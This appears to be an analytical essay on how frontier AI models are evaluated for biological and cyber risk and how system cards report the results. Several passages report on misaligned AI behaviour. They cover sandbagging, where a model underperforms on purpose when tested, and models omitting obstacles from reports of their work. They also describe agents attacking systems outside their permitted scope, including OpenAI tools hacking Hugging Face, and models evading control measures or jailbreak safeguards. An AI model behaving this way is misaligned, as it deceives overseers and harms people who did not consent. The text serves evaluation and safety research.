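The last two steps often happen before the evidence is complete. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra, it was still running benchmarks and relied on preliminary results. Under this approach, a model gets the stricter treatment until tests rule out the dangerous capability. Shevlane and colleagues would start even earlier, by testing smaller models before a big training run and the new model at intervals during it. They think sufficiently worrying results should delay or pause the training.

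### Uplift and the biology trials

A model can do well on a biology exam and still add nothing for an attacker who could find the same answers in a library. That is why many thresholds are set in terms of uplift, which can be calculated as a difference:

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success with other resources)

where P is a probability. To estimate it, researchers need a comparison group that works without AI. Investigators of real attacks don't have one and use looser definitions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, judged by the speed, scale and depth of the attack.

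The research organisation Active Site ran a trial with such a comparison group in a working laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. All had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone.

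The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The AI group could use the leading models of the time, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and, from August, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models ran without safety classifiers. The scorers did not know which group had produced each sample.

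The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with AI managed it, or 5.2%, against five of the 76 without, or 6.6%. The estimated uplift is slightly negative:

0.052 − 0.066 = −0.014

With so few successes, chance could easily have produced a gap of this size. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.038

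and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −9 to +6 percentage points. The approximation is rough when successes are this rare, but it is good enough to interpret the result. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, an uplift of 21.6 points, and the data are hard to reconcile with an effect that large. They are compatible with an uplift of six points, which would nearly double the success rate of the internet group. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

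Subtracting one success rate from another can also make a serious change look small. If AI raised a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the uplift would be only 0.09 percentage points, but ten times as many attempts would succeed. Safety decisions should therefore be based on the ratio and the likely number of attempts as well as the difference.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. In an analysis pooling all five tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished,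 so it deserves less weight than the preregistered main outcome.

The benefit was small partly because the models made mistakes. They frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People also used the models poorly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe.

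Uplift appears much larger when the tasks require no lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer, and reports that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or some 12 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of success rates slightly exaggerates the gain. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with AI scored 27.7% and those without it scored 5.1%.

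The laboratory trial is a poor guide to current models. Its newest model dates from August 2025, and better models would presumably make fewer of the mistakes with sequences and materials, although they might not help as much with manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, the tasks were separate, and some were simplified. Anthropic now treats its recent models as able to give meaningful help with known weapons (CB-1), and a null result from mid-2025 is weak evidence against that.

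### The Zero Energy result

Cybersecurity tests can come closer to the real act, because attacking a simulated network hurts nobody. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds such networks, known as cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

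The institute then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It had stronger security than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. The figures in the table are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

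| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be well below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of twelve successes in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Even a 78% success rate would be alarming at $168 per run. The models received only an objective, and AISI observed them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

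Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion.
- One of the usual Windows protections was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
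- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not represent public use, where safeguards are on. Other test conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. Zorz notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much either model would help a human attacker.

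AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical. The result bears mainly on the part of OpenAI's definition about new kinds of attack, because a test on one simulated company can't establish that a model could find unknown flaws in many real systems. The test's most serious gap is that it had no defenders, since a real security team would have had hours to notice the intruder and shut it out. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still valid, because that model failed every attempt on the same range.

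### Safe because it cannot

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were reassuring for the same reason that the other models' successes were alarming. A developer can build a safety case on failures like these. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument, and its core is short:

1. If the model could cause the catastrophe, it could do the proxy tasks.
2. Testers made a serious attempt to get the model to do the proxy tasks, and it could not.
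3. So the model cannot cause the catastrophe.

The developer must also show that the model will not gain the missing ability after release, whether by learning or because somebody modifies it. The developer must show too that its testers are about as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to do harm. If they are not, the proxy tasks may test the wrong methods, and a model could fail all of them and still be dangerous.

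An inability argument treats a model's errors as evidence that it is safe, whereas most evaluations count them against its safety. A recent example is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. A system card reports a new model's tests, risks and safeguards, and the developer publishes it with the model. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 (known weapons) but not CB-2 (novel weapons), partly because the model "did not improve on several of the weaknesses" that had kept the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses limit how well the model can stand in for scarce experts.

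Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company holds its judgement on the earlier model "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, finds that most of the case for it rests on tests with human participants, in which the model failed to show sound strategic judgement, produce expert-level ideas or give well-calibrated technical advice. The review suggests that fewer than ten experts may have judged these failures, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, a different group might have reached a different verdict.

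Any developer would want to fix those weaknesses. A pharmaceutical company would pay for better judgement and better-calibrated advice, and it is hard to improve these for medicine without also improving them for weapons. Ordinary product development will therefore tend to remove the weaknesses that count as evidence of safety.

As well as relying on these weaknesses, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the general-use versions of its most capable models. Those safeguards provide a second line of defence if the judgement about CB-2 is wrong.

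### When the model has not shown its full ability

An inability argument is only as good as the testers' attempts to elicit the ability. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can prove a model has an ability by getting the model to demonstrate it, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach.

The consulting firm Booz Allen set 18 models the task of breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an inexpensive harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and keeps track of its work, then closed the gap. A developer that had used the first ranking to argue that its model was harmless would have been relying on the absence of a harness that an attacker could have added.

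The strongest check that Clymer and colleagues describe is supervised fine-tuning. Testers perform the proxy task themselves, record how they did it, and train the model on these demonstrations. If the model still fails, that is good evidence it lacks the ability. They prefer this to reinforcement learning, which strengthens successful behaviour and so can't help if the model never succeeds during training. Fine-tuning can also miss an ability if the model could have done the task by a different method from the one demonstrated, or if there were too few demonstrations.

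A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that could tell it was being tested, and had learned that high scores bring restrictions, might give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly, and its errors would look exactly like inability. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can expose this, but Clymer and colleagues think a sufficiently advanced model might resist even that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models' covert capabilities might be stronger, and their awareness of evaluations more common, than the company believes.

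Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety to cover such mistakes. Testers create easier versions of the dangerous task and find where the model starts to fail. If it can't manage even the easy versions, a better harness or a little more effort is unlikely to enable it to do the full task. Their example is GPT-2, a 2019 language model so limited that nobody needed a sophisticated test to rule out a catastrophe. Developers of today's leading models rarely have that margin for skills such as cyberattack.

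### Tests that run out and tests that are too easy

A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that their results no longer distinguish them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. It scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's release. The perfect score did not show how far the model's ability exceeded what the old test required.

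Saturation is a particular problem for an inability argument, because it relies on tests that the model fails. Anthropic's best tests of automated AI research have saturated, and the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the company as less confident than before in its "low" risk rating in that area. A company whose tests have saturated has to rely instead on surveys, internal productivity figures and expert judgement, which are all harder for outsiders to check.

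Evaluators can postpone the problem by sorting their tasks by difficulty. The security company Irregular groups challenges on real systems by predicted difficulty, so that a stronger model will usually still fail some of them. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, harder tests take time to build. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, but the new models solved it the first time the institute tested them.

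Tests can also overstate danger, most often because the proxy task is easier than the real act. Novices who used AI to answer questions at a computer made far larger gains than those who used it to grow cells and assemble DNA. Virology questions test only part of what a weapon-maker would need. A cyber range without defenders tests whether a model can find a way in, but not whether it can avoid being caught.

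An easy proxy test can still be well designed. If a model fails a task that is much easier than making a weapon, testers can be fairly confident that it cannot make the weapon. If it passes, they have learned only that this particular obstacle is gone. That is weak evidence of danger, and a company or a journalist who treats it as proof that the model can make the weapon is misreading the result.

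Evaluators can therefore start with cheap, easy proxies, which rule out danger from the weakest models, and reserve expensive tests such as laboratory trials for models that score well. But these trials are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after their trial ended, and by then developers had released newer models. A company that waited for such a trial before adding safeguards would leave users with an unprotected model in the meantime.

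### What replaces inability

In 2025, Anthropic could no longer rely on an inability argument for Claude Opus 4, because the model's scores had improved too much for the company to confidently rule out uplift to novices trying to develop weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model would provide such uplift, but it activated a stricter set of protections as a precaution.

Clymer and colleagues expect other developers to do the same. They rate inability arguments as potentially strong but hard to scale to very powerful systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities too. They describe three kinds of argument that could replace inability arguments.

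| Argument | What the developer claims | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | A gain in dangerous ability, or ability that the tests missed |
| Control | The model and its users could not cause one with the existing restrictions in place | A way around the restrictions, or theft of the model |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | Rare inputs or new conditions that make it misbehave |
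| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge that the model is safe | Advisers that are mistaken or dishonest |

Control is the natural successor because it keeps much of the same logic. The developer now argues that filters and monitoring prevent anyone from getting the model's help to make a weapon, even if the model could provide it. Testers attack these restrictions to look for failures. This argument may eventually stop working too, since a very capable model might find ways around the restrictions that no human tester has considered. Control also depends on keeping the model secure, because a thief could run it without restrictions.

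Trustworthiness arguments would still work as systems became more capable, but Clymer and colleagues believe that a cautious version for advanced systems will require fundamental research. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about all three successor arguments, which lacked well-established methods and had not been stress-tested in the real world. The paper adds that, assuming more capable systems pose greater risks, the stakes will be higher by the time developers depend on these arguments.

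For some dangers, companies already justify releasing a model by how well they control it rather than by its inability to do harm. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating, so it could not have argued that the model was unable to do harm. Its case relied on safeguards, and it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

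### Safeguard tests, where lower is better again

When a safety case rests on safeguards, errors mean more danger, as they usually do. The security company Gray Swan publishes break rates, which measure how often an attempted jailbreak succeeds. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, GPT-6.2 Astra has a break rate of 1.4% per attempt for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, which came out in the same week of November 2026, has higher rates of 5.7% and 6.2%.

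A low rate per attempt is less comforting when attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 24 attempts would be

1 − 0.971²⁴ ≈ 0.51

or slightly better than even. Real attempts are not independent, because a request that fails once will often fail again and because some attackers are much more skilled than others. In Gray Swan's public competition in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. But only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, managed it at all. A developer therefore has to estimate how persistent and how skilled its attackers are likely to be, and limits on repeated attempts or bans on suspicious accounts may help as much as a lower break rate.

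Break rates also need to be combined with capability results, since a jailbreak is only dangerous if the answer is usable:

chance of dangerous help per attempt = break rate × chance that the answer is good enough to use

Suppose an old model's safeguards break on 10% of attempts, but only 2% of its answers would be useful to an attacker. The chance that an attempt yields dangerous help is 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.2%. The new model's safeguards break on 3% of attempts, but half of its answers would be useful, so the chance rises to 0.03 × 0.50, or 1.5%. Although the new safeguards break less than a third as often, each attempt is 7.5 times as likely to give an attacker useful help.

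## What model cards and system cards report

Developers report their capability and safeguard tests in system cards, which grew out of the model card, a much shorter kind of document that dealt mainly with errors.

### From two pages to more than two hundred

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed that developers publish a model card with each trained model. The card would explain in a page or two what the model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. Separate results for each group are useful because a model that is right 95% of the time overall might be right far less often for older women.

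One of their examples is a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its card breaks down the errors by age, by gender and by the two combined, using several measures. One of them is

false discovery rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true positives)

If the model labelled 100 older men as smiling and 30 of them were not, the false discovery rate for that group would be 30%. Mitchell and colleagues found a much higher rate for older men than for other groups. All of these figures concern harm from failure.

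The smile detector's card also lists finding smiling photos as a suitable use and detecting emotions as an unsuitable one, because the people who labelled the training photos judged only how the faces looked. This entry could warn a buyer against using a working model in the wrong setting, but it includes no number.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) still covered hallucination and bias, and added weapons, cyberattacks, influence operations and economic effects. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe the model. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran preliminary tests of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help, and found it ineffective. The card also compares an early version with the one OpenAI launched, which shows how the model behaved with less safety training. It says hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful,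 because people trust it more.

Anthropic published a card of more than 200 pages for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Its chapters cover the thresholds in the company's scaling policy, cyberattacks, harmful requests, agent safety, alignment, model welfare, and capabilities. The card keeps little of the original model card format. It refers readers to Anthropic's Usage Policy for prohibited uses, and tests of political and social bias take up about seven pages. A general-purpose model has far too many intended uses to list, unlike a model that detects smiles, whose few intended uses fit on a page.

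### Which way the numbers run

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) labels its main safety tables "higher is better", which is helpful because a higher score is worse on many of the capability tests. In November, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The table lists some of the main tests from these cards and Anthropic's. The last column is an interpretation, since neither company sorts its tests by failure and success.

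| Test | Model | What the testers count | A higher number is | Harm it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5.1 | Quality of answers to health questions | Better | Failure |
| Factual questions without reference material | Mythos 5.1 | Right, wrong and withheld answers | Better for right answers, worse for wrong ones | Failure |
| Bias Benchmark for Question Answering | Mythos 5.1 | Answers that rely on a social stereotype | Worse | Failure |
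| Blocker deception | GPT-6.2 | Reports that omit an obstacle the model met | Worse | Failure |
| Production Benchmarks | GPT-6 Astra | Difficult conversations in which the model stays within safety policy | Better | Mostly success |
| Static jailbreaks | GPT-6 Astra | Known attacks that the model refuses | Better | Success |
| Indirect prompt injection | GPT-6 Astra | Malicious instructions in outside material that the model resists | Better | Both |
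| ExploitGym | GPT-6 Cyber, Mythos 5.1 | Known software flaws turned into working attacks | More dangerous | Success |
| RNA sequence design | Mythos 5.1 | Skill at designing genetic sequences | More dangerous | Success |
| Influence campaigns run by agents | Mythos 5.1 | Performance against simulated people | More dangerous | Success |

Anthropic's biology tests are in two chapters. The chapter on thresholds includes RNA design and a test about the protein shells of a virus used in gene therapy. A high score on either is a reason to suspect that the model has reached CB-2, the threshold for helping to create novel weapons. The chapter on capabilities includes protein design and organic chemistry, and Anthropic reports there that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life-science benchmarks. The skills tested in the two chapters overlap, as do the people who might use them, so a reader looking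 for dangerous abilities needs both.

The capabilities chapter also contains HealthBench, one of the tests closest to the nurse's question about a child's drug dose. Anyone who reads only the chapters with "safety" or "safeguards" in their titles will miss it.

Comparisons with older models tend to favor the new one. OpenAI's existing models had nearly reached the maximum score on earlier tests, so it built its Production Benchmarks from real conversations that those models had not handled well. This puts the older models at a disadvantage. Similarly, AI attackers wrote the jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI describes those models' lower refusal rates as expected. To guard against the possibility that Astra had merely learned particular tricks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

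The choice between a success rate and an error rate also affects how large a change looks. In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants an instruction in a web page or document so that an agent reading it will obey the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI reports that resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, a gain of less than four percentage points. The attacks' success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about 18-fold. The agent fails its user in each successful attack, but a more skilled agent can do more for the attacker.

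### Scores that combine failure and success

An automated audit by Anthropic found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall in Mythos 5.1 than in the earlier Claude Opus 5. However, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. These behaviours mostly cause harm from failure. It also cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was quicker to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check, both of which make harm from success more likely. A customer worried about unreliable work could reasonably prefer the newer model despite its worse overall result.

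The factual questions have a similar problem. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net accuracy was about the same. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and its successor gets 56 right and 27 wrong. If the score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, it barely changes:

50 − 20 = 30

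56 − 27 = 29

But users who believed every answer would be misled 27 times instead of 20. A nurse would want to know the number of wrong answers as well as the net score.

Safeguards can also produce false positives, where a filter blocks a harmless request. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber ability. The company knowingly accepted more harm from failure, such as a programmer who can't get help with legitimate security work, to prevent harm from success. Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5.

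### The thresholds each model met

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's verdicts on the two models. Zvi Mowshowitz is a blogger who reviews the major system cards at length and also covered the successors to Fable and Mythos 5.1. The table shows the verdicts for both companies' models.

| Model | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
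| GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | High | Critical | Below High |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 met, CB-2 not met | No threshold | Not met |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 not met | No threshold | Not met |

Anthropic still tests for cyber ability, although it has no threshold for it. It describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber ability of any models it had released by then.

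OpenAI's ratings have risen quickly. The company rated the GPT-5.6 models High for both cyberattacks and weapons, but not for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released externally with a High rating for self-improvement. Astra's scores on the biology tests used for the High level fell slightly, but this did not lower its rating. The fall might be chance. Mowshowitz worries that the model may have recognised the tests and underperformed on purpose, though he is more concerned about this possibility in general than about these scores.

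The biology results for Mythos 5.2 show how much a verdict depends on judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes findings from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to use the model on two scientific problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

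These are people's estimates of what would have happened without the model, so they are weaker evidence than a trial with a comparison group, such as the one by Hong and colleagues. No report in Anthropic's exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have changed that conclusion. This is a serious weakness, because outsiders who can't apply the threshold themselves can't tell when Anthropic has applied it too leniently.

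He disputes the verdict on automated research. Days earlier, the evaluation group METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Faster research inside one company is not exactly the same as the doubled rate of AI progress that would cross Anthropic's threshold, but the estimate is too close to a doubling to show that the threshold has not been crossed.

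Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training could run influence campaigns, and the model scored in the range for the company's Tier 2 threshold on harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. These are good reasons to distrust a high score, but they do not show that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cyber evaluations that had made the company less certain.

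### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a version of GPT-6 Astra on 5 November 2026 that is tuned for security work. The model finds software weaknesses and proves that attackers could exploit them. Companies often hire testers to attack their systems in this way, and agree in advance on a scope, which sets out what the testers may attack. An agent that breaks into a machine outside the scope has attacked somebody who did not consent, or part of a client's system that the client wanted left alone.

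Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was still investigating how its tools had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two OpenAI employees said the agents had created a message board and posted information there about vulnerabilities they had found.

GPT-6 Cyber is much better than its predecessor at both staying within its scope and attacking. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) also reports the attack scores and the change of rating.

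| Measure | GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs with an attack outside the permitted scope | 5.51% | 0.07% |
| ExploitGym score | 32.1% | 48.5% |
| Cyber rating | High | Critical |

The error metric in the first row fell by a factor of about 79. ExploitGym is a capability evaluation that tests whether an agent, given a known flaw in a program, can turn it into an attack that runs code of the agent's choosing. The rating depends on capability, so better obedience could not have kept it at High.

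A model's obedience protects outsiders only if the person who sets the scope is honest. If a criminal puts a hospital's network in the scope, a model that attacks only the hospital has followed its instructions perfectly. The new model's greater skill would help the criminal, and the old model's tendency to stray would not have been much of an obstacle.

A rough calculation shows how the two changes combine. Suppose that any attack the model attempts succeeds at its ExploitGym rate. For honest users, the chance that a run ends in a successful attack outside the scope is

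GPT-5.6 Cyber: 0.0551 × 0.321 ≈ 0.0177

GPT-6 Cyber: 0.0007 × 0.485 ≈ 0.0003

which is a fall of about 98%. For malicious users, who attack on every run, the chance of success rises from 0.321 to 0.485, or by about half. If *m* is the share of runs by malicious users, the chance that a run harms somebody who did not consent is

GPT-5.6 Cyber: 0.0177(1 − *m*) + 0.321*m*

GPT-6 Cyber: 0.0003(1 − *m*) + 0.485*m*

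The new model causes fewer successful attacks on unwilling targets if *m*, the share of runs that are malicious, is below about 0.096, and more if it is above. But criminals choose targets for damage or profit, so their attacks are probably worse than accidental ones. If each malicious attack did 100 times as much damage as an accidental one, the break-even point would fall to about one malicious run in a thousand.

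The real figures will differ, because the two rates come from different tests and neither represents ordinary use. The calculation still shows why the fall in one rate can't cancel the rise in the other. Their combined effect depends on who the users are, which neither test measures.

### Why release such a model at all

OpenAI limits access to GPT-6 Cyber to keep the share of malicious users low. It first offered the model to some approved customers in Daybreak Red, its programme for security work that needs the fewest restrictions, and plans to extend access to the rest. A separate tier, Daybreak Blue, gives defenders a more cautious model.

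The argument for such a release is that defenders can use an attacker's skills to find flaws before criminals do. Bot Mutiny reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working attacks for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same supporting software. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity and began fixing soon after receiving the reports. A working attack helps defenders by proving that a flaw is dangerous and needs fixing quickly.

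Ordinary models refuse many security requests. According to Axios, GPT-5.6 Cyber responded to 95% of requests about advanced security tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% and the version available through Daybreak Blue to 2%. A 95% response rate would be a very bad result for a public chatbot on a refusal test, but a model that responded to only 1.5% of these requests would be nearly useless to a vetted tester. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5.6 Cyber answered a request for a Mac program that bypasses password prompts and decrypts a browser's cookies, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused.

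OpenAI also says the window for cyber defence is narrowing. If attackers will soon have comparable models anyway, withholding this one from defenders would only waste time. The Firefox flaws are good evidence for this argument, since people who never used the model will have a safer browser.

Finding a flaw protects users only after the software's owner fixes it and they install the fix. An attacker can often work out the flaw from the published fix and use it against people who have not updated. Vetting companies may also fail, because an approved company can have a dishonest employee or lose control of its account. Vetting also does not prevent theft of the model itself.

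Bot Mutiny points out that the figures all come from OpenAI's own tests. AISI's cyber range provides independent evidence that closely related models are highly capable, but it does not confirm the rate of attacks outside the scope. That rate is also harder to trust than the ExploitGym score, because a model that recognises a test might stay within scope only during the test, but it can't fake a working attack. In a September revision of its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

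The general-purpose GPT-6 Astra had the same combination of results. It also has a Critical cyber rating, and in OpenAI's simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI also saw more signs that it could recognise tests, which makes its good behaviour in them somewhat less reassuring.

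### One model under two names

Anthropic sells one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that anyone can use Fable because it has strong biological and cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access through a verification programme for life sciences or cybersecurity. Anthropic began this arrangement with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

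The 5.1 models also came with a third arrangement, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1. It scans a company's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review. Every business with an enterprise subscription can use it, including those that could not get direct access to Mythos. These businesses benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws, but the product is harder to misuse than direct access because it is built for repair.

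All three use identical weights, so a capability score for one applies to the others. Refusal test results transfer less easily, because Fable's filters may stop a request that Mythos would answer. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they are the same underlying model. That is reasonable for tendencies that come from training, such as deceiving users, but not for the chance that a terrorist gets a useful answer, which also depends on filters.

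Danger depends on the user as much as on the model and its safeguards, so none of the three can be called safe or dangerous on its own. Suppose a vaccine researcher and a terrorist both have access to Mythos and ask for the same help with a virus. The model, safeguards and answer are the same, but only the terrorist intends to harm people. If both use Fable instead, the filters may stop the terrorist, but they may also stop the researcher, a false positive that would harm the researcher's work.

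Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying ability and Fable 5.1 to learn what the public will experience, and it identifies which model it used in each chapter of the card. Readers would overestimate the risk from ordinary users if they took a dangerous result for Mythos as a description of the public product. Filters that run outside the model would not be stolen with the weights, so readers who took a reassuring result for Fable as a description of the weights would underestimate the risk of theft.

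Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of a model, and Anthropic's use of two sets of safeguards with one underlying model illustrates their point well. The model's abilities still matter, since Anthropic needs both sets because the model can do things that the company is unwilling to offer everybody.

### What the cards leave out

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no main chapter or section on employment, people's dependence on AI or the concentration of power, though it has a 27-page chapter on the model's welfare. Anthropic studies some of AI's wider effects separately, but someone who relied on the card to compare the model's risks would not learn about those effects.

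Six tests in the card measure performance on professional tasks, including office documents and legal work, and Anthropic presents better results as an achievement. The results may also indicate which jobs a model could take over, but none of the tests measures how many workers lose their jobs or how many employers stop hiring. The companies treat replacement as a threshold only for their own field, AI research, because of its effect on the speed of AI progress. The GPT-4 card did discuss effects on the wider economy.

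OpenAI has begun to test for emotional reliance, one form of dependence. It is among six areas in which OpenAI checks how its model treats users under 18, and GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. The model is not supposed to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for their real relationships. The test examines replies in difficult conversations, so it can show whether the model follows those rules but not how many teenagers have come to depend on the chatbot. Dependence might develop over hundreds of conversations that are each acceptable.

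Anthropic's card comes closest to addressing power, with its tests of election integrity and influence campaigns. These tests cover people misusing the model to affect politics, but not what a government or company could gain from having a much better model than its rivals. This omission matters more because access to some models is restricted. Giving Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber only to approved organisations reduces the risk of misuse, but it also lets the developer choose who has the most powerful tools.

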